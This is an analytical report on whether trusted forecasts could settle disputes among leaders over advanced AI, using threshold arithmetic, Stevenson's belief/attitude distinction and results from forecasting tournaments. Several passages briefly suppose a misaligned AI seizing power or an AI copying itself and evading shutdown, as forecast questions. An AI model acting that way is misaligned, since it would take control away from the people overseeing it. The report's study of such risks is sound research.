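# Whether better forecasts could resolve leaders' disputes over advanced AI

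## What do funders of forecasting tools assume about disputes over AI?

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work that now needs human minds. Leaders of governments and AI companies disagree about how to get through it, and a small group of philanthropists and researchers think better predictions would narrow the disagreement. They think leaders disagree partly because some of them are wrong about what AI can already do or what it will do in a few years, so a forecast that everyone has good reason to trust should reduce the disagreement. How much it would do so depends on why leaders disagree, and they may have reasons other than error.

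At least four disputes were ongoing at the end of 2026. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addressed several of them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for federal legislation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported the reply of a congressman who wants a ban instead. InfoCom's Greek news report, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), covered Amodei's demands alongside President Trump's warnings about strict rules.

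| Dispute | The question | Positions on record | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Should companies slow down, stop or push on? | Amodei wants a slowdown without a pause; Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control | Common Dreams |
| National regulation | Should federal law bind AI developers? | Amodei wants compulsory tests and a power to block training; Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress | InfoCom |
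| Chip exports | What may American firms sell to China? | Amodei would stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment | InfoCom |
| A US–China agreement | Could the two countries accept joint limits? | Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first | Common Dreams |

### Forecasts and the tools that make them

A forecast here means a stated probability for an event that someone can later check, such as a 30% chance that Congress passes a federal AI law before 2028. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But someone who gives heads a 50% chance before every coin toss is perfectly calibrated without providing any useful information. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects from a philanthropic grantmaker, therefore asks for scores that also reward high probabilities on events that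 then occur.

The simplest tool is the automated forecaster, usually an ordinary language model inside a program that takes it through a research process. The blogger Scott Alexander tried one for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, on the grounds that more than 200 viruses cause colds and few people will bother with a daily nasal spray against a mild illness. Superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, can charge over $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to produce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. FutureSearch, the company whose system Alexander tried, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

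Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition, wants tools that do more than give probabilities. Its *Design sketches* (2026) describes a scenario planner in which the user enters a situation and a proposed action. The software simulates what would follow hundreds of times, with a language model playing each actor, and reports the likely outcomes and the points that determined them. *Design sketches* also describes a tool that takes a public statement and lists the incentives that probably lie behind it. "AI adviser" is a looser term for a system that a leader consults on policy much as she would her staff. An earlier Forethought paper, *Project ideas* (2024), describes a possible non-partisan government agency that would supply such advice, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office.

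The best automated forecasters are now roughly level with human professionals on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting platform, compares the two in a benchmark called FutureEval, using real events whose outcomes are not yet known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

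Leaders disagree over harder questions, though. Whether a slowdown would let China catch up is a conditional question about AI that won't be answered for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander lists all three features among what AI forecasters have yet to master. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests human and machine forecasters, had found that the AIs of the time were significantly worse at conditional questions than at unconditional ones. The best forecasters, both human and AI, have also underestimated AI progress year after year.

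### The theory of change

Funders use "theory of change" to mean the steps by which they expect a grant to improve the world. Nobody seems to have written out the full theory of change for forecasting tools, but the proposals together suggest roughly the following.

1. Funders pay for better forecasting tools.
2. The tools produce better forecasts, or forecasts cheap enough to have on many more questions.
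3. Leaders see the forecasts and believe them.
4. Leaders who now believe the same things disagree less about what to do.
5. They make better decisions.

This report examines the step from shared beliefs to smaller disagreements. That step assumes that the disagreements rest partly on factual error, so a forecast can reduce a dispute this way only to the extent that error contributed to it. The step before it is also disputed, as people have argued for years over whether forecasting changes decisions at all. Forethought notes that once it is clear which side an AI's answer favours, people on the other side have a reason to deny that the AI is reliable. This is the reason for the advice to secure agreement on the methods early, before anyone knows what results they will produce.

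Forecasting tools could also be useful without settling any disputes. A president who misjudges a danger can do great harm even when she has no opponent, and a good forecast might prevent that.

### Who holds the assumption, and in what words

*Project ideas* starts from the danger that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, seizes power. Very few people want that to happen. Most of the risk must then come from future people "making a mistake, underestimating risks that turned out to be real", and excellent, trusted advice would reduce it significantly. (Carl Shulman, who has made his own case for AI advisers, supplied many of the ideas.)

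This argument is fairly strong for takeover, because nearly everyone would lose, but weaker for the other disputes. A chip manufacturer and a defence official may agree on exactly what exports to China would do and still want different things. Even with takeover, a person can dread the outcome and still accept a small chance of it for the sake of the gains.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that AI systems with strong track records, if people trusted them enough, "could help to align expectations between parties" to a dispute. Aligned expectations still fall short of a deal, and the paper proposes separate tools for negotiating and verifying treaties, for cases where local incentives keep groups from an outcome that would benefit all of them. So Forethought does not attribute every dispute to error. It thinks the whole family of tools, including automated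 safety research, deserves far more effort, and that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) should focus on it now.

*Design sketches* also describes an effect on everyone else. Forethought expects that if many people have similar analyses, it will become much harder to manipulate a story or to profit from knowing more than others do, because the analyses create common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. The paper calls trust a central challenge and concedes that the same tools could help schemers as much as anybody.

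The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the view most plainly. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, it guesses that "most harmful decisions don't happen because people really want to cause harm", but because they misunderstand a situation, fail to see the consequences, or miss a solution that would have been better for everyone. In a note, it says only that the underlying assumption, that people usually mean well, "at least seems reasonable".

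That guess contrasts error and missed agreements with ill will, but it leaves out the case where two leaders both mean well, have their facts right, and still oppose each other. A missed agreement also need not involve a factual error. Another of the notes cites the political scientist James Fearon, who traces many wars to difficulties in sharing information or in making reliable commitments. Better information might help with the first difficulty. The second is a commitment problem, in which an agreement fails because nothing will hold one party to its promise later, and both sides may fully understand that.

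At least one party to the disputes describes them in similar terms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that people like him could see where progress was heading, while those who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something closer to a consumer app. He writes that it was hard to persuade most policymakers and companies that anything but laissez-faire made sense. He is not a neutral witness, since his account attributes the mistake entirely to the other side.

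Forethought and 80,000 Hours supply arguments, while Coefficient Giving offered funding. Its call for proposals, open until 6 February 2026, planned about $8–10 million in total, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It said AI is so unfamiliar and moves so fast that "decision-makers are likely to make significant mistakes", some of them catastrophic. That worry is mostly about error, whether or not leaders disagree. But Coefficient Giving also invited proposals for "arbitrators", tools to help opponents talk to each other. One version would read a debate and suggest bets that the two sides could make. This suits factual disagreements, because people can bet on what will happen but not on what ought to happen.

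On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to pay for fewer projects than it had planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason, so the closure isn't evidence for or against the assumption.

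Toolmakers now have fewer funders to approach. In the discussion *quri is moving into maintenance mode*, one toolmaker wrote that most funders in the effective altruism movement now concentrate on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risk. Hedge funds are normally the quickest commercial buyers, a founder of the start-up Preseen says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A rival, Mantic, has also worked for the British government.

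### Four reasons to disagree

If factual error is one candidate explanation for the disputes, there are three others, and most real quarrels probably mix them.

A factual disagreement is a difference in what people believe is true or will happen. For example, if two walkers argue about whether to take coats because one expects rain and the other doesn't, a good weather forecast ends the argument.

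People have a value disagreement when they want different outcomes or differ over whose interests count. A couple may know exactly what it would cost to have the husband's mother live with them, and how much work it would be, but still argue about it because the wife's priority is their privacy and the husband's is his mother.

Risk appetite is how large a chance of disaster someone will accept for a given gain. Two friends with the same savings and hopes might see the same odds for a start-up, yet one buys shares while the other leaves her money in the bank.

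A strategic incentive is a reason to act that comes from what rivals may do or from the benefits of taking a public position. For example, two shopkeepers on the same street would both rather close on Sundays, but each opens because the other might. A forecast would not tell them anything they don't already know.

The funders' assumption resembles an older one about politics in general. In Slate Star Codex's *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), Alexander contrasted two views of political disagreement. Mistake theorists see politics as similar to medicine, where doctors argue over the diagnosis but all want the patient to recover. Conflict theorists see it as similar to war between groups with different interests, where debate settles little. On their view, an employee can "debate" a pay rise with the boss, but the result depends mainly on how much power each has.

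Alexander leaned towards mistake theory, but with growing doubts. He wrote that it was "looking less plausible these days" that everyone in government is a good person who only needs the right facts. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, he called simple versions of conflict theory clearly wrong, but added that this does not automatically make simple versions of mistake theory right.

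Factual disagreement fits mistake theory, and value disagreement can look like conflict, but differences in risk appetite and strategic incentives fit neither very well. Two friends can agree on a share's prospects and still differ on whether to buy it, without either being mistaken or hostile, because one is more willing to risk a loss. Shopkeepers who would all agree to close on Sundays may stay open because they don't trust each other to keep the agreement. Similarly, a leader who believes a frightening forecast about AI and pushes on anyway may be neither ignorant nor hostile, but willing to take the risk or unable to trust her rivals to stop.

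## When does agreement on the facts lead to agreement on what to do?

A simple calculation, devised for this report with invented numbers, shows when a forecast could lead such a leader and her critics to agree on what to do.

Suppose a leader can either push on with advanced AI or slow down. Pushing on brings a loss L if there is a catastrophe, which has probability p, and a gain B otherwise. Slowing down has a value of zero. Pushing on is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is more than zero when p is below B/(B + L). That fraction is the leader's decision threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which she would rather slow down.

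The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. If a leader thinks catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as success would be good, her threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If she thinks it would be only three times as bad, her threshold is 1/4, or 25%.

Doctors use the same arithmetic to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy, so it makes sense only above some probability of illness. The more good it does relative to the harm, the lower that threshold is. Here, slowing AI development is the treatment, and the gain the world gives up is the side effect.

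### Two leaders and one forecast

Ada, the leader with the 5% threshold, thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% and wants to slow down. Ben, the leader with the 25% threshold, thinks it is 1% and wants to push on. Their dispute looks like one about the facts, since her estimate is twenty times his.

Ada and Ben now receive a forecast that both trust enough to adopt as their own. If it puts the risk at 1%, Ada joins Ben in pushing on, and if it puts the risk at 40%, Ben joins Ada in slowing down. If it puts the risk at 20%, Ben accepts that Ada was right about the risk but still wants to push on, because 20% is below his threshold for slowing down.

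So whether their dispute is factual depends on the forecast. A forecast below 5% or above 25% would end it, and one in between would leave them opposed. Published estimates fall in all three ranges. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists several that the campaign group PauseAI collected. Both leaders would push on if they accepted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and both would slow down if they accepted AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 50%. They would still disagree if they accepted the 20% given by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer.

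A forecast can also start a dispute. Suppose Ada and Ben both put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and agree to continue development. A trusted forecast then puts it at 10%, which is more than Ada will accept, though Ben still would. They had always differed over how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the gains, but at 2% that difference didn't affect their decision.

| Effect of the forecast | Estimates before | Forecast | What they want afterwards |
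|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the dispute | Ada 20%, Ben 1% | 1% or 40% | Both push on at 1%; both slow down at 40% |
| Leaves the dispute | Ada 20%, Ben 1% | 20% | Ada slows down, Ben pushes on |
| Creates a dispute | Both 2% | 10% | Ada slows down, Ben pushes on |
| Changes nothing, as both were already on the same side | Ada 4%, Ben 1% | 2% | Both push on |

Leaders who agree may also change course together. If both start at 2% and the forecast is 40%, they agree before and after, but the forecast changes their decision, which could be worth more than settling a dispute. Leaders who disagree can also swap sides. If Ada had started at 1% and Ben at 40%, she would have wanted to push on and he to slow down. A forecast of 10% would then have made her want to slow down and him want to push on.

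If Ada and Ben had the same threshold, they would agree on what to do whenever they accepted the same forecast. The closer leaders' thresholds are, the more likely a shared forecast is to bring the agreement the funders hope for. Thresholds can differ because leaders value different things or tolerate different amounts of risk.

### Beliefs and attitudes

At 20%, Ada and Ben agree about the risk but disagree about what to do. In *Facts and Values* (1963), the philosopher Charles Stevenson called factual disagreement "disagreement in belief". He contrasted it with disagreement in attitude, in which one person favours something and the other opposes it or favours it less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* repeats his example of a boy whose mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous. The boy agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play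 anyway.

Stevenson's example of a wage dispute involves both kinds of disagreement, in attitude and in belief. The union wants higher pay and the company opposes it, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. The disagreement in attitude determines which facts are worth arguing about. If the company proved that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union would call this irrelevant. Once the company agrees to the raise, the argument ends, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

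Forecasts can be irrelevant in the same way, however hard they are to make. Learning whether the risk is 8% or 12% would not help Ada and Ben agree on what to do, because both figures lie between their thresholds.

It can be difficult for observers to tell which kind of disagreement they are seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another of Stevenson's examples, in which a chess expert opens weakly against a novice. The expert may believe the opening is strong, or he may know it is weak and want to be kind. Similarly, a leader who goes ahead may think the risk is small or may think a large risk is worth taking. Ben thought both at the start, so his critics could easily have supposed that his low estimate of the risk fully explained his choice.

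Stevenson thought nobody knew whether people who agreed on all the facts would want the same things. Attitudes often follow beliefs, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after learning that it burns. But two people could share every belief, make no mistake in their reasoning and still want different things because of their temperament, upbringing or social position. Stevenson thought it was useful to assume that shared beliefs would lead to shared attitudes, because this encourages people to look for errors in what they believe, but that the assumption had no "proper foundation of probability". The funders' assumption is more modest, but it is still a guess about how closely attitudes follow beliefs.

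Evidence can influence more of what people want than this may suggest, because many apparent values are partly means to something else. In an essay on the philosopher John Dewey, Stevenson doubts that people want much wholly for its own sake. A man who loves skiing may like it more if he thinks it is good for his health, and less if it keeps him from his work. Likewise, "our country must stay ahead in AI" sounds like a value, but a leader who says it probably wants the lead partly for security or prosperity. If good evidence showed that a narrow lead would bring neither, she would have less reason to want it. She may also want her country to be first simply because it is hers, and no forecast will change that.

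### Evidence about the gains

A threshold can depend on factual beliefs too. Ben's threshold may be high because he expects AI to make everyone rich, not because he cares less than Ada about a catastrophe.

Growiec and Prettner calculated how much this could matter. They imagined a ruler who cares about everyone's welfare and must decide whether to accept an economy run by AI, which would grow faster but might bring immediate extinction. Without AI, the economy would grow by 1.75% a year. L is the value of that future without AI, which extinction would destroy, and B is the value AI would add to it.

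If AI raised growth to 5% a year, the ruler would accept an extinction risk of up to 8.7%. Her limit would be almost 20% at 10% growth and about 45% at 30% growth. These figures assume that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and that she discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

Two leaders with identical values could therefore have thresholds of 9% and 45% because one expects modest growth and the other expects explosive growth. If both accepted a 20% forecast of catastrophe, they would still disagree about what to do, and it would look as if they had no facts left to discuss. But a growth forecast they both trusted would give them the same threshold and end the dispute. Forecasts meant to settle arguments about AI should therefore cover its benefits as well as its dangers.

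The size of the gains matters much less if extra wealth loses its value faster as people grow richer, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic. In one such case, the ruler accepts a risk of only 0.11% at 5% growth and 0.28% at 30% growth. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Two leaders who shared a forecast of the risk would then rarely disagree about what to do, even if one expected 5% growth and the other 30%. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% would make both slow down.

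Some people would accept far less risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues for developing AI slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. If that figure is read as the highest acceptable risk, it implies that a catastrophe would be about 100,000 times as bad as the gain would be good. A leader who held this view would want to slow down under almost any current forecast, so better forecasts would hardly ever change her mind.

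### Options in between

Leaders usually have options between pushing on and slowing down. Doctors have a similar choice when they can order a test before deciding on treatment. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the higher one, and orders the test only between the two.

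A middle course might be to continue developing AI under compulsory safety tests. Suppose this careful path keeps 80% of the gain and cuts the chance of catastrophe by three quarters. Ada then continues without the tests if the forecast chance of catastrophe is below 1.3%, takes the careful path up to about 16%, and slows down above that. Ben's thresholds are 6.6% and 84%.

| Forecast of catastrophe if they push on | Choice with two options | Choice with the careful path added |
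|---|---|---|
| 1% | Both push on | Both push on |
| 3% | Both push on | Ada is careful, Ben pushes on |
| 10% | Ada slows down, Ben pushes on | Both are careful |
| 20% | Ada slows down, Ben pushes on | Ada slows down, Ben is careful |
| 40% | Both slow down | Ada slows down, Ben is careful |

Ada and Ben now agree when the forecast is 10%, where they used to disagree, but they no longer agree at 3% or 40%. With these numbers, the careful path widens the range of forecasts at which they disagree. But the disputes are milder, because there is no longer any forecast at which Ada wants to slow down and Ben wants to push on regardless. Counting how often leaders disagree would miss this improvement.

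### Several risks at once

People can also give the same p and mean different things by it. Researchers and industry leaders often state their estimates as p(doom), the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally includes human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating the number. Ada and Ben could both say 20% when Ada means extinction and Ben means a comfortable life under permanent machine rule.

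Whether that life would count as doom is partly a question of values, which gives some support to philosophers who reject Stevenson's sharp division. Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, discusses Hilary Putnam's thesis that facts and values are too entangled to separate clearly. A forecaster can avoid much of the difficulty by asking about something specific, such as human extinction by 2100, but then the forecast doesn't cover the other outcomes that worried people.

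Even two people who mean the same thing by doom can reach the same figure by different routes. Growiec and Prettner break it into four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that, if its goals were good at first, nobody can correct them when they later prove wrong (p₄). The chance of doom is then

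p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the combined probability is 19%. It is 20% if AI is certain to arrive, takeover and bad goals each have a 30% chance, and p₄ is 50%. Someone with the first set of estimates thinks AI may well never arrive, while someone with the second thinks everyone has to prepare for it. They could easily disagree about how much to spend on preparations, despite their similar totals. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the separate steps, so forecasters could try to produce some.

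The model has so far treated slowing down as safe. Suppose instead that if Ada or Ben slows down, there is a 10% chance that a less careful developer causes the same catastrophe anyway. Ada's threshold rises from 5% to 14.5%, and Ben's from 25% to 32.5%. At the 10% forecast that first divided them, both would now push on. They would need to agree on the dangers of both pushing on and slowing down, and the danger of slowing down depends on what other developers do. Those developers may be making the same calculation about them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two competing states, the level of risk at which each would pause depends on the gap between their capabilities.

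## Can better forecasts bring beliefs about AI risk together?

Unlike most real opponents, Ada and Ben both believed every good forecast they received. Researchers have twice tested whether weeks or months of argument would narrow the gap between people with opposing views of AI risk, and their estimates hardly moved.

The larger attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments. Even so, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The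 two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, partly to answer such critics. It chose people who disagreed even more sharply and gave them a single topic.

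### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the study, and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants.

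The organisers asked the sceptics to read essays on AI risk before they began. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's position. Between calls they argued on a forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone turned combative. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked for 31 hours.

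At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The definition of existential catastrophe covered only human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

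The gap shrank by about five points, nearly all of it because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six credited events outside the study: GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public had begun to respond. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because of these events. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news, so the debate itself probably narrowed the gap by less than five points.

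Scholars who have worked with their opponents in this way give mixed accounts. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had run studies that showed when each side's theory held. The AI forecasters could not run experiments to test their predictions about 2100.

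Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap that remained. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had broader differences in worldview.

The researchers found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement. In a final survey, members of each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theory. Sceptics knew that their opponents thought nobody had found a way to make advanced AI share human goals. One sceptic, whom the study calls Blake, wrote from the concerned group's point of view and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

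However, a person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Ezra Karger, who helped run the study, addresses this objection in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He sees no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. Nobody has tried spending that long, but few leaders will spend even 80 hours on the subject.

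### What would change their minds by 2030?

If the groups disagreed about the near future, waiting a few years might settle the matter. Participants and organisers therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. They came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each.

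For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen. A good crux needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect, because an event that would greatly raise someone's estimate but almost certainly won't occur is unlikely to change her mind.

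"Value of information" combines the two. Write U for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and C for the event in the candidate crux. The study's worked example fits this formula:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an estimate has moved. For a new estimate a and an old estimate b,

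KL(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

It is zero if the estimate stays the same, and a one-point change raises it more when the old estimate is close to zero.

In the example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and otherwise she will lower it to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the question of whether an AI will do this has a value of 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of what she could possibly learn. The concerned group's leading questions did about as well. Each participant's own best question was worth 5.3% of that maximum to the median concerned participant and 9.5% to the median sceptic.

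The table shows the median answers to six of the questions, all about events by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't show any one person's answers.

| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
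| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US requires tests before companies release AI | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

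Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If the safety researchers halved their estimates, the median sceptic would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect those whose reasoning they trust to have good grounds for changing their minds, though deference could also explain it. Either way, a forecast that persuades one group may have little effect on the other, so a single trusted forecaster may not settle the dispute.

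The groups also disagreed widely about whether the US would make testing compulsory, but the answer didn't change either group's median estimate of risk. Participants may still have thought tests useful. Most seem to have considered what the world would be like if such a law passed. The tests might reduce the danger, but Congress passing the law might also suggest that AI had become more alarming.

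### How far the best crux would close the gap

A question can teach both sides a great deal and still leave them as far apart as before. The researchers therefore used a second measure, "value of discrimination", for how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. The published results fit this formula:

VOD = D − [q × D(if C) + (1 − q) × D(if not C)]

D is the present disagreement between two people with estimates a and b, calculated as KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). The other two Ds are their disagreement after each possible answer. The weight q is the pair's combined probability that C will happen, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A negative VOD means the answer should increase their disagreement.

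The best shared crux was the first question in the table, whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers calculated the measure for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake and a concerned participant whom the study calls Yael.

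| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if evaluators find it | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Their combined probability of the finding is about 22%. On the logarithmic scale, the answer should remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap, which leaves 21.48 points. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives 21.7. By either method, the best question that 22 people could find in two months should narrow the gap by about one point.

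Blake's view would hardly change whether or not evaluators found the alarming result. The gap is expected to narrow because Yael would worry somewhat less if seven more years passed without it. If evaluators did find it, Yael would worry more and the gap would widen.

Even the one-point narrowing depends on whose probability we use. With Yael's 31.5% probability for the finding, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because if she expected new evidence to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. Blake gives the finding only a 15% chance, which makes the expected gap 20.9 points. Evidence can be expected to bring such a pair together only if they disagree about what it will show, and then only by the one who expects the other to be surprised.

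The same logic applies to the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, so a small expected change doesn't show that a person is stubborn. The median sceptic would multiply their estimate by ten if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Surprising evidence could therefore have a much larger effect than the 5% figure implies.

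Results for other pairs varied a lot. Learning the answer to the METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, a concerned participant. Learning whether the safety researchers had changed their minds would probably move Riley and another sceptic, Claire, further apart, because both participants thought a change of mind unlikely. Riley's estimate would rise from 30% to 33.8% if the researchers hadn't changed their minds and fall to 15% if they had, while Claire's would stay at 0.0000001% either way.

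Each question in the study covered one event, so the results don't show how several surprises together would affect the disagreement. The study may also have left out better questions. And people may have read the same question differently. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture a machine defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a minor incident that only technically counts. Still, the results give little reason to expect the next few years to settle the argument about AI risk by 2100.

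### The next thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the organisers asked about a wider range of disasters caused by AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the world's population falling by half, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any disaster on the wider list by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
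| Any disaster on the list, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any disaster on the list, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any disaster on the list within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are also separate medians, so the periods don't add up to the last row.)

Much of the agreement came from widening the list of outcomes. The concerned forecasters' estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times theirs for the wider list by the same date. The tournament had shown a similar pattern. Karger says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that experts put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters at 1%, while their estimates for the sudden death of at least a tenth of humanity were 20% and 9%.

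The rest of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% probability and the median concerned participant 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics thought the last few tasks might be hard to automate, as they have been with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also saw a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

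Leaders disagree over what to do this decade, so agreement about the risk by the year 3000 is less useful to them than it may seem. Someone who expects the danger in 2300 can reasonably want to wait for better safety research, while someone who expects it in 2040 can't. Forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities may therefore help leaders more than another estimate of the total risk.

Some people might agree on policy even if their forecasts differ. One sceptic saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The median estimates for a disaster of that size by 2100 were 1% among sceptics and 32% among the concerned. If everyone's threshold for acting were below 1%, this gap would not affect what they wanted to do. But this was one participant's comment, and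 the study collected probabilities rather than policy preferences.

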